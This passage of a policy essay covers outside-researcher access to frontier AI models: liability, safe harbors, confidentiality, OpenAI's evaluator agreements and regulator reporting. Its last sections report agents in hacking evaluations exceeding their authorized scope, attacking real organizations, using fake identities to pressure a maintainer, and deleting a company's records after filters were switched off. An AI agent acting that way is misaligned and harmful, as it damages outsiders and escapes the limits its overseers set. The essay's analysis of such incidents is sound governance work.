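The best-known case of an academic passing on a platform's data involved Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, describes the events in its December 2019 *Complaint* against Kogan and Alexander Nix. Nix ran Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that wanted to predict American voters' personalities from the Facebook pages they liked.

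Kogan's lab already had an app that could collect Facebook profiles. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop apps from collecting data about a user's friends, but it gave existing apps another year, which made Kogan's old app more valuable than a new one. On May 29 Kogan set up a company, Global Science Research (GSR), and six days later GSR signed a contract with SCL Elections, an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica.

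SCL and Cambridge Analytica paid for a survey that gave participants a few dollars each to answer questions and share their Facebook profiles. About half at first refused to share them. The app then told participants that it would not download their names or "any other identifiable information", but it collected their Facebook user IDs, which link directly to their profiles. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people took part, which gave the app access to data on 50 to 65 million of their friends.

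Kogan's company, GSR, could not comply with both Facebook's platform rules and its contract with SCL. The rules forbade app developers to sell users' data or pass it to data brokers. The contract required GSR to deliver personality scores matched to voter records, and a later addendum also required some of the underlying Facebook data. After press reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete the data. Kogan and SCL certified that they had done so, but according to the FTC, other people or companies still held the data, or models built from it, four years later.

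Kogan and Nix settled with the FTC, which prohibited them from making false statements about how they handle personal information and required them to destroy the data and any work derived from it. The FTC had charged them with deceiving the app's users; breaches of Facebook's rules were for Facebook to enforce. The FTC also ruled against Cambridge Analytica, which did not respond to the complaint. The company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018, so a claim for damages against it would have been worth little.

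Facebook received the large penalties. In 2018 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it £500,000, the most the law then allowed. In a statement reproduced by the privacy site PogoWasRight, the ICO said Facebook had failed to make "suitable checks on apps and developers using its platform". The law firm Edwin Coe pointed out that the app's breach of Facebook's own rules made no difference to the fine. Facebook later paid without admitting liability, according to the law firm Hunton.

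The US penalties were far higher. *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (Kint, 2026) lists a $5 billion FTC penalty in 2019 and a $100 million settlement over misleading statements to investors about the risk that others would abuse user data. In August 2026 Meta, Facebook's owner, agreed to pay another $459 million to 46 states and two territories. In October, in a separate case brought by New Mexico, a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled users about their privacy (Axios, *Meta hit with $25 billion penalty for misleading Facebook users*, 2026).

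Facebook's penalties were for its own conduct, not simply for what Kogan did. Regulators and courts faulted what it told users and investors, how it checked apps and how it protected the data. In Canada, a federal appeal court found that Facebook had invited millions of apps onto its platform and had not adequately supervised them, according to CJME, a Saskatchewan radio station. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in March 2026 and reserved judgment, according to CIPPIC (2026), a Canadian legal clinic. One issue in the appeal, as Bennett Jones' *Privacy Goes to the Top Court* describes it, is how far an organization must monitor the third parties to which it discloses personal information.

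The Facebook case differs from brokered model access in two ways. Privacy law gives companies duties towards the people whose data they hold, but a model's dangerous answer may contain no personal data. Facebook let almost anyone register an app, whereas a broker would examine each applicant. But the more carefully a broker claims to vet applicants, the more a developer or a court will expect of it.

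### Who should answer for misuse

The argument for holding the researcher responsible is that the researcher knew the limit, could easily have respected it and chose not to. Other people may have made the misuse easier, but they didn't make that choice. However, few researchers could pay for the damage. If the biologist's buyer poisons a water supply, the biologist's savings will not cover the victims' losses. Personal responsibility therefore works better as a deterrent than as a source of compensation.

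A university has more money than the researcher, and there are good reasons to involve it, since it hired the researcher, can train and discipline staff, and gains grants and prestige from their work. Courts in England and the US accept a version of this reasoning in the doctrine of vicarious liability, which requires an employer to pay for certain wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault.

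Selling a toxin recipe, however, is not part of a biologist's job. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues over a personal grudge. Kogan's university could have made a similar argument. The FTC described GSR's project as "separate and apart from" Kogan's university duties, and named only Kogan and Nix in its complaint. But the project reused an app that belonged to Kogan's university lab, which could have weakened the university's argument.

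A developer that wants the university to answer for deliberate misuse should therefore make that a term of the contract. Mozilla's template does this by making the signatory responsible for everyone it authorizes. Universities can reasonably resist such a clause, because professors choose their own research and nobody at a university reads every question they put to a model. A university might more readily accept responsibility for its own failures, such as ignoring a complaint about a researcher or failing to report that someone had left.

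The broker's responsibility depends on what it was supposed to check. The developer lets a stranger use its model because the broker has approved that person. If an ordinary check would have revealed a serious problem and led the broker to refuse access, the broker's carelessness helped to cause the misuse. For example, a broker that never asked about outside businesses could miss a scientist who had just set up a company to sell the results. Kogan founded GSR after building the lab's app, so a broker should ask again at each renewal and whenever a project changes.

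Vetting can establish who applicants are, who employs and funds them, and whether they have broken similar rules before, but it cannot reveal what they will later decide to do. If brokers were liable for every approved researcher who turned out to be dishonest, they would probably admit only people from famous universities. It is fairer for the contract to list the required checks and make the broker liable if it skips one or does it carelessly, rather than whenever a researcher deceives it.

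The contract needs a separate clause on supervision after approval. Hurel and colleagues assign vetting, personnel screening and the review of session logs jointly to the developer and the evaluator, and the review of query patterns to the developer alone. Their scheme has no separate role for a broker. If two parties share a duty and the contract doesn't divide the work, each can say that it relied on the other. A sensible rule would require whoever can see the logs to monitor them. If the model runs on the developer's computers and the broker sees nothing after approval, the broker can't reasonably be held responsible for missing a strange pattern of queries.

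One argument for making the developer bear at least some of the cost of misuse is that it built the capability and decided to let outsiders use it, sometimes without the usual safeguards. It also benefits from the research and can normally cut off access faster than anyone else. The strongest reason for caution is that a developer that must pay for every dishonest researcher's misuse can avoid the risk by refusing access to all outside researchers, which would leave the public with only the developer's own account of its models.

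Despite that objection, a developer should answer for its own mistakes, such as granting more access than the experiment needed or ignoring a warning. Facebook is an example of the latter. DataIQ's *ICO confirms maximum £500,000 fine for Facebook* reports that the company learned of the misuse in December 2015 but did not suspend SCL's parent group until 2018. With a dangerous model, a delay of a few hours could matter.

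### Safe harbors for good-faith research

The threat of a lawsuit or a suspended account also discourages honest researchers, especially when their work looks like an attack. Safe harbors are meant to reduce that threat. In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues observed that developers' ordinary terms of service often prohibited research on safeguards. They asked each company to offer a legal safe harbor, promising not to sue researchers who work in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. They also asked for a technical safe harbor, a promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

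Longpre and colleagues argued that these promises would not protect criminals, because researchers would have to justify their conduct afterwards. This safeguard works better for lawsuits than for suspensions, because a court can examine the evidence for months, while a developer that sees someone asking about toxins has to decide at once whether to close the account. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty and suggested that independent third parties could review projects in advance or hear appeals after a suspension, both of which a broker could do.

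OpenAI responded to a draft of the proposal by extending its existing safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

In January 2026 HackerOne introduced its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, standard wording that any of its customers can adopt. The statement defines good-faith AI research as testing for flaws or unintended results in a way designed to avoid harm, with the findings used mainly to make the system or its users safer. Conduct that may fall outside the definition includes demanding payment before revealing a flaw, taking sensitive data and copying the model to build a competing product. The statement would not protect the biologist who sold the recipe, but it might give some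 protection to the researcher who published after a long silence, because it contains no rule on when to publish.

A company that adopts the statement promises not to sue good-faith researchers or report them, even if they get around technical protections. It also exempts their work from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis". If somebody else sues, the company will, on request, help make it known that the research was in good faith. The statement contains no express promise to keep a researcher's account open, so it provides less of a technical safe harbor than Longpre and colleagues wanted. It also covers only research reported to the company while the program is active, so a cautious researcher would submit a report even after finding nothing.

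The parties may still disagree about what good faith means. HackerOne advises companies not to decide this alone or withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides can't agree, it advises them to look to established practice, but it doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute. In its bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action but reserves "final and sole discretion" to judge good faith. Such a clause lets a company decide whether to protect a researcher whose findings embarrass it. An access agreement could instead leave the decision to the broker or an independent reviewer.

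Hurel and colleagues propose "liability waivers/safe harbour provisions for good faith research" in agreements with evaluators. A developer that signs a waiver gives up certain claims in advance. Hurel and colleagues place this proposal next to the duty to report dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours, which suggests a reasonable exchange in which the researcher gets protection and the developer gets early warning. A waiver should exclude misuse as defined here, or the biologist could rely on it too.

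### Who has adopted them

It is hard to tell how many companies have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor statement. HackerOne (2026) named no adopters when it announced the statement. Adopters can display a badge on their program pages, but there appears to be no public count. The *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) by pwnkit, a security tool maker, found that 171 of the 590 programs visible to one account had adopted HackerOne's older safe harbor for ordinary security research. The audit's raw data is private, and its figure does not cover the AI version. New programs get the older safe harbor by default but have to choose the AI one.

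The leading developers appear to offer less. The AI safe harbor field in Anthropic's May 2026 program record on HackerOne is empty. Anthropic's bounty also excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. OpenAI (2026) launched a safety bounty in March that covers problems such as hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent. It too excludes jailbreaks, apart from occasional private campaigns on particular harms, and the announcement contains no promise of legal protection. Neither company responded to CyberScoop's request for comment when HackerOne launched its statement (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). A researcher who wants to test safeguards through a broker should therefore get permission and protection in the access agreement.

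### Prosecutors and outsiders

A developer's promise not to sue covers only the developer's own claims. Prosecutors act for the public and can bring charges without the developer's consent. The developer's permission can still be important, because US anti-hacking law punishes access without authorization, and written permission to test a system gives a researcher that authorization, at least within its limits. But permission to test a model is no defense to a charge of selling instructions for a weapon.

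In 2022 the US Justice Department announced it would stop bringing anti-hacking charges over good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. A study of whether a model gives biased medical advice, for example, may have nothing to do with security. The policy also guides only federal prosecutors, who could change it, and states have their own computer crime laws.

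Copyright law leaves a similar gap. The US Copyright Office concluded that the federal ban on breaking digital locks does not apply to several common techniques for testing models. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, researchers can cite this conclusion if someone threatens to sue, but it isn't an exemption, and other techniques may still be legally risky.

If a test reaches another company's server, that company can sue regardless of what the developer has promised. HackerOne's statement acknowledges that third parties "are not bound". OpenAI's safety bounty requires researchers who test connections between its models and outside tools to follow the tool operators' terms.

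A broker can reduce this risk when it knows in advance whom a test might affect. In its bounty program, the code-hosting company GitHub may share non-identifying details of a report with an affected third party, but only after that party has promised not to take legal action against the researcher. A broker could ask a cloud provider or toolmaker for the same promise before an experiment begins, but it can't ask people whom nobody expected the experiment to affect.

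## Leaks and the limits of confidentiality

A leak happens when material that the access agreement protects reaches someone who isn't allowed to have it. This can happen even when a researcher runs only approved tests. Whether the cause is misuse or carelessness, the developer's options depend mainly on what was leaked. It could be the model's weights, a credential such as an access key, outputs from a model that isn't public, details of the developer's security, or knowledge that a researcher carries from one developer to another.

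### What escaped, and whether anyone can get it back

Leaked weights are as hard to recall as publicly released ones. A court can order the people it can identify to delete their copies, but it can't find everyone who downloaded the file, and few universities could pay for the loss. Preventing a leak is therefore far more valuable than any later remedy, and the most effective duty is for the researcher never to hold a copy of the weights.

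A lost access key is much easier to deal with. The developer can cancel it in minutes and issue another once someone reports it missing, so the main duty is to report the loss at once. The agreement should treat a researcher who does so more leniently than one who waits. Canceling the key doesn't undo what a thief has already done with it. If the thief used it to collect answers about toxins, those outputs have leaked too, and the developer will need its logs to identify them.

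Non-public outputs include transcripts, test scores and written reasoning from a model that the public can't use. How long they need protection depends on their content. Competitors care about an unreleased model's score on a coding test mainly until it launches, but working instructions for growing a pathogen stay dangerous, so a single confidentiality period wouldn't suit both. The agreement could end the duty of confidentiality for ordinary results when the model is released, and maintain it for dangerous details as long as the danger lasts.

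Security details, such as a way past a safeguard, usually become less useful to attackers once the developer fixes the problem, so any publication deadline should leave time for a repair. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

A right to advance notice should cover only problems that the developer can fix. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* reserves the term "security vulnerability" for a reproducible problem that could soon give malicious people meaningful help and that has a feasible technical fix. It puts most problems with a model's behavior in a separate category, "behavioral flaws". This distinction is useful for an access agreement because a model's tendency to flatter its users, for example, may have no patch, and researchers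 who had to wait for one might never publish.

Knowledge is the hardest thing to protect because it can leak without anyone moving a file. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If one of its staff learned an unpublished training method at one company and mentioned it at the other, the first company might never find out. Even if it did, a court can't make someone forget a method the way it can make them return a laptop. The practical duties are to disclose conflicts of interest, keep project teams separate and observe a cooling-off period, which usually keeps a person away from a competitor's work for a set time. The protocols for OpenAI's embedded pilot include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

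Confidentiality duties must leave evaluators free to use their general skills. Someone who learns at one company that short tests miss a certain kind of deception should be able to run longer tests at the next. Otherwise each evaluator could work for only one developer, and nobody could compare the companies.

Secrecy can also leave other developers exposed to the same flaw. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, observed that researchers sometimes report a flaw to one developer when several have it. They proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to route reports to everyone affected. A broker that works with several developers could do this if its agreements let it warn the other developers that a type of attack works, without revealing whose model the researcher was testing.

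### Two leaks by approved users

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, for noncommercial research. Researchers applied for the weights, and Meta approved applications case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. Meta appears never to have publicly identified the person responsible.

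Suing that person would have been difficult even if Meta had known their name. Meta had charged researchers nothing for LLaMA, so it could not point to lost sales, and in July 2023 it made the next version available for most commercial uses. A developer that sells access to its model would find it easier to show a loss. Marking each recipient's copy differently could help the developer trace a leak, and the risk of discovery might deter some people, but tracing a leak would not recover the weights.

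In March 2026 The Guardian reported that researchers had repeatedly exposed UK Biobank data by accident. Many had published their analysis code on GitHub, as journals often ask them to, and left data files in with it. In April a UK technology minister told Parliament that sellers had advertised Biobank data on Chinese shopping sites owned by Alibaba. At least one listing appeared to cover all of Biobank's volunteers, although the data contained no names or addresses. Alibaba removed the listings, and the government did not believe that anyone had bought the data.

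Biobank traced the advertised data to three research institutions and withdrew their access. It also paused access to its research platform while it tightened limits on what users could export. Neither measure compensates the volunteers whose data was advertised. Withdrawing access from a whole institution gives its managers a strong reason to supervise their staff, but it stops the work of colleagues who did nothing wrong. The pause affected even researchers at institutions with no connection to the leak.

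The GitHub accidents could easily happen in AI research too, since code for testing a model is often stored with transcripts and may contain an access key. A university should be able to fix such an honest mistake by reporting it, canceling the key and retraining the team. Withdrawing the whole university's access makes more sense if the university hid the leak or ignored earlier ones.

### OpenAI's published contract terms

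The best public evidence of what a developer requires from outside testers is an appendix to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which gives excerpts from OpenAI's agreements with organizations that test its models before release. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so testers may not all have signed the same terms. One clause covers publication, one covers confidentiality in general, and one limits most secrecy to two years. The two-year clause uses different names for the parties, which suggests it comes from a different form of contract.

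The publication clause lets testers use their work for non-commercial research and academic publication. They may not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission, and they must submit everything for "review and approval in writing" before publishing it. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit the reasons for refusal or set a deadline for a decision. A developer could therefore block a paper by not reviewing it, as it could under Anthropic's bounty rules.

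Under the publication clause, confidential information includes non-public models, their outputs and any work a tester produces using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the proposed publication date. If a tester studied a model in May and OpenAI released it in June, the model's answers could therefore stop being confidential under this definition. But the definition also covers versions and snapshots of a model, and companies often give testers an early snapshot that the public never gets. Results from that snapshot could stay confidential indefinitely, even though they may be the best evidence of how the finished model behaves.

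The general confidentiality clause is even broader. It covers almost any information about OpenAI's business and technology that the tester receives, all of the tester's work product and the terms of the agreement. The tester can use this information only to perform services for OpenAI. Read literally, the clause would stop an evaluator that designed a test for OpenAI from using it on another company's model, because the test is work product. An evaluator should ask for an exception that covers its own methods and software.

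Keeping the terms secret can also prevent a report's authors from explaining who approved it or what they had to leave out, and without that information readers can't judge the report properly. A developer may have good reason to hide a price or the location of a secure room, but much less reason to hide a rule about who controls publication. OpenAI itself made some of these rules public when it published the excerpts.

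The two-year clause is more generous to researchers. It ends the duty of confidentiality two years after OpenAI discloses information, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. In general, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. If OpenAI told a tester about a launch date and a training method on March 1, 2026, the tester could discuss the launch date on March 1, 2028, but might still have to keep the method confidential. If they disagreed about whether the method was a trade secret, the tester would have to stay silent or risk a lawsuit. Requiring the developer to label trade secrets when it discloses them would prevent many of these disputes.

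The two years start at each disclosure, not at the end of the project, so a long project would have several expiry dates. The same clause exempts noncommercial research publications from confidentiality if the information comes from a publicly available version of OpenAI's technology. The publication clause has no such exception and requires approval even for work on a released model. Two testers could therefore run the same experiment on the same public model, and only one would need OpenAI's permission to publish it.

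The excerpts contain no liability or indemnity clause, so they do not show what a tester would owe for a leak. If the full contracts also lack one, a tester in breach would owe damages under ordinary contract law, with no agreed cap. The publication and confidentiality clauses refer to the tester as a "Supplier". OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* set out further duties for suppliers that handle its confidential data, and these duties may apply to testers as well.

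### Publication review in practice

A developer's review can change what an outside evaluator publishes. In 2025 METR examined OpenAI's methods for estimating how dangerous gpt-oss, a model with openly released weights, could become if someone retrained it to cause harm. METR (2025) disclosed one material edit made after OpenAI's review. METR had compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had followed up on a recommendation for clearer risk thresholds. OpenAI considered the draft confidential, so METR removed the comparison at its request but did not change its own conclusions.

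The edit was small, but it removed evidence of how OpenAI had responded to criticism, one of the things readers of an outside review most want to know. METR's note about the removal was therefore valuable. A researcher who has to cut something should always be able to say that the developer asked for the cut and describe in general terms what was removed.

METR (2026) reported that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. Lawyers and security staff can judge whether a report reveals a secret, but communications staff normally look after a company's reputation. Their power to approve the post makes it harder to believe that the review concerns only secrets and factual errors.

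A developer also publishes its own account of the testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it reports on testers' findings in its model documentation "where possible and relevant". If the tester can't publish without permission, the developer's account may be the only one the public sees.

### The embedded assessments

The agreements for OpenAI's November 2026 pilot give at least two of the four evaluators more freedom to publish than the 2025 excerpts do. Transluce has editorial control over its report on how OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. OpenAI receives the report in advance and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can state publicly whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security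 Committee will get an unredacted version.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about internal-only models. The restriction protects trade secrets and launch plans, but it also hides what Transluce learns about the models outsiders know least about. A compromise would be to delay those results for a fixed period, or to let Transluce publish a conclusion without the technical details.

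Transluce can take disputes over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than leaving the decision to the team whose work is under review, but OpenAI's own organization still makes the final decision. A brokered access agreement could instead give that decision to the broker or to an expert both sides accept.

Apollo Research, which is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, negotiated similar rights. According to Apollo's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not solely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

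Apollo also agreed to publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer may misremember or guess. But some facts, such as why a manager overruled a warning, may exist only in people's memories. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and its effect on the conclusions, so readers at least know that something is missing.

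Under one of the other two agreements, METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behavior. According to the plan Mowshowitz quotes, METR would set its own priorities within that run. Under the other agreement, Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Goodfire's work resembles consulting, so stricter secrecy is easier to justify, but OpenAI shouldn't then present the work to the public as an independent check.

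These publication rights are less useful if the evaluator sees too little to reach a conclusion. Apollo had planned to study training, testing and internal use, but in December 2026 its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, thought this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

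OpenAI disputes Meinke's account. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the statement a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI intended to give. Chen also expressed disappointment at an attempt to influence decisions during talks. The disagreement may be partly about timing, if OpenAI planned to widen access later. An access agreement could reduce such disputes by listing the models, records and staff available to evaluators at each stage, with dates.

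Chen's complaint about timing suggests that the contract should also specify when evaluators can speak publicly about their access. Apollo Research described its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the pilot. If evaluators can use that right only in a final report, a developer could restrict access for months before the public heard about it. Letting them use it at any time would give them more bargaining power but might make the developer less frank in negotiations. One solution would be to require evaluators to give the developer a few days' private notice before complaining publicly about access, unless there is an urgent danger.

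Evaluators with employee-like access, such as METR's team at Anthropic, learn more secrets, so a developer can reasonably ask for stronger confidentiality protections. But wider access doesn't justify giving the developer more control over the evaluators' conclusions. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's model development, and NPR reported that it had raised concern among people in the field. This suggests that an evaluator with deep access can still publish uncomfortable findings.

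*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, calls for continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. With a fixed schedule, a missing report would be obvious, whereas few people notice when a developer delays a single paper. In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for full editorial control and openness about the terms of each evaluation. Transluce's and Apollo's agreements come closer to that standard than the 2025 excerpts do, but both still let OpenAI ask for evidence to be removed.

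### Reporting a danger to a regulator

Some information should reach a regulator even if the developer objects. For example, an evaluator might discover that a model broke out of its test environment and that the developer has decided not to tell anyone. The two-year clause in OpenAI's excerpts permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, but the evaluator must still try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The clause doesn't mention voluntary reports, so if no law requires the evaluator to report the escape, warning a regulator could be a breach of contract.

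US law only partly protects people who disclose confidential information to report a danger. They are immune from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But a dangerous model may not violate any law, and the immunity doesn't expressly cover claims for breach of contract. Under California's 2025 frontier AI law, developers can't stop their own employees who work on catastrophic risks from reporting those risks to the authorities, but the law probably doesn't cover an evaluator employed by METR or a university.

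The access agreement should permit confidential reports to a regulator when an evaluator reasonably believes there is a serious danger. The evaluator should disclose only what the regulator needs, which would almost never include the model's weights or working instructions for a weapon. The evaluator shouldn't have to warn the developer first, because a warning would give the developer time to seek a court order or pressure the evaluator.

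Developers have some reason to worry about such a clause. An evaluator might misunderstand what it has seen, and a government office might leak the report or have to release it under freedom of information laws. Developers might also share less if they expected frequent reports. Limiting the clause to serious dangers and secure channels would reduce those risks, and a false alarm in a confidential report does much less damage than one in a newspaper. Escalating to a board committee is useful for ordinary disagreements, but it isn't enough if the board knows about the danger and has chosen to keep quiet.

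### Correcting a public claim

A developer might announce that independent experts tested a model and found no serious risk, when the experts actually said they had too little time to tell. If their work and the terms of the agreement are confidential, they can't correct the announcement without the developer's approval. The public would then be worse off than if there had been no evaluation, because the experts' names make the claim more believable.

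The agreement should let evaluators correct any public statement about their work, using about as much detail as the developer used. If the developer reveals only a conclusion, evaluators could correct that conclusion but not release every transcript. They could give one or two working days' notice so that the developer can fix the statement itself, but they shouldn't need its permission.

Apollo's and Transluce's agreements provide part of this protection, because both groups can describe how restrictions affected their work. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could still prevent a public correction of a developer's claims. If OpenAI publicly claimed that one of those models was safe and Transluce had found otherwise, Transluce could tell the board committee but apparently not the public. A better rule would lift the ban on any subject the developer has chosen to discuss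 publicly.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who talk to evaluators face a different risk, because the developer can dismiss them. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

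The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, describes Korbak as METR's technical contact during the investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's own autonomous systems had carried out the attack. The three wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time, and denied being the source of a leak to the press. They feared that the dismissals would make former colleagues afraid to speak. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

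Both accounts could be partly right. An employee can have permission to work with an evaluator and still send it something the permission doesn't cover. The public statements don't show whether that happened here. To decide, an independent reviewer would need to see the messages, the policies in force at the time and the instructions the three had received.

The embedded pilot deals with unclear permissions by restricting who can talk to whom. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, NPR reported. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The list makes clear which employees can talk to the evaluators directly, and it limits accidental disclosures. But an employee with a serious concern may not want the company to know about it, and Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx,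 argued that conversations with staff help evaluators find what they have missed.

A developer could keep the list for routine technical discussions and give every employee a confidential way to raise a safety concern with the evaluators. The evaluators would have to protect any secrets they heard, just as they do with information from approved staff. The developer should also promise not to punish employees who use this route in good faith, and put that promise in their employment terms, since employees don't normally sign the access agreement.

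## Harm to outsiders during authorized testing

Hugging Face took no part in the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, choosing each step and using software tools. Misuse and most leaks involve someone breaking a rule, and the contract can say who is responsible for that person's actions. But in the summer of 2026, several AI companies and a UK government institute disclosed cases in which models attacked outsiders during approved tests run by approved people. Data use agreements offer little help with such cases because they were written for records, which can't act.

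### AISI's test on the open internet

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government body that tests the most capable AI models, sometimes before their release. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses for hacking exercises, in which an agent has to break into a network and find a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those runs, all on the live internet and aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

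In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. Mythos 5 also mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI has identified no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

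AISI had deliberately chosen the two settings that made this possible. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters that block dangerous hacking requests. It wanted to measure the most the models could do, and it says both choices were common practice among evaluators.

AISI also made mistakes. In some runs, its instructions led the agent to the false conclusion that it could solve the exercise only by going outside it. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and was slow to reconsider that decision as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the activity began, and contained the activity within about an hour.

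According to OpenAI's own account of the test (2026), the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI informed OpenAI on August 3, six days after discovering the activity. AISI had briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the first day, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

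| Role in the AISI test | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Supplied the models that went out of bounds | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Lowered the safeguards | AISI, which can switch the filters off as a trusted tester |
| Built the environment | AISI, including the internet access |
| Wrote the task | AISI |
| Monitored it | AISI, through general security monitoring |
| Told those affected | AISI, working with GitHub to reach GitHub's users |

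### Irregular's misconfigured environment

Irregular is a private company that builds hacking tests for AI developers. Its exercises resembled AISI's, except that the developers expected them to have no internet connection, but they had one. After OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar, Anthropic discovered the open connection.

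Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models got into the systems of three organizations. It attributes the models' internet access to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, so they at first mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

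Outsiders suffered harm in these cases. In one exercise, Irregular had given the imaginary target a name that matched a real company's web address, and a Claude model copied that company's user data and deleted some of its records. Another model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. One of these was at a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials. A third model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

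In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it found in August after its first search had missed it. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its first report hadn't noticed the intrusions.

Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website, again because the site's name matched that of an imaginary target. OpenAI says Irregular has found no effects beyond the site's own data. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in August Meta also confirmed an incident involving Irregular. Irregular told Martin that the three companies' cases involved "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", but would not say whether any other client was affected. So some outsiders may still not know that a model attacked them.

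Less is public about Meta's test, so the table covers the other two developers.

| Role in the Irregular tests | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied the model | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Lowered the safeguards | Anthropic, which ran the models without its usual filters | Unclear, though OpenAI confirms that safeguards were lower than usual |
| Built the environment | Irregular | Irregular |
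| Wrote the task | Anthropic wrote the instructions, and Irregular chose the imaginary target in at least one test | Unclear |
| Monitored it | Neither company in real time | Unclear |
| Told those affected | Anthropic | Unclear |

Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. They could have checked every route to the internet before the tests, watched the logs live or read the transcripts more carefully. Nobody appears to have had the job of confirming that the connection was closed.

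### Three ways to assign responsibility

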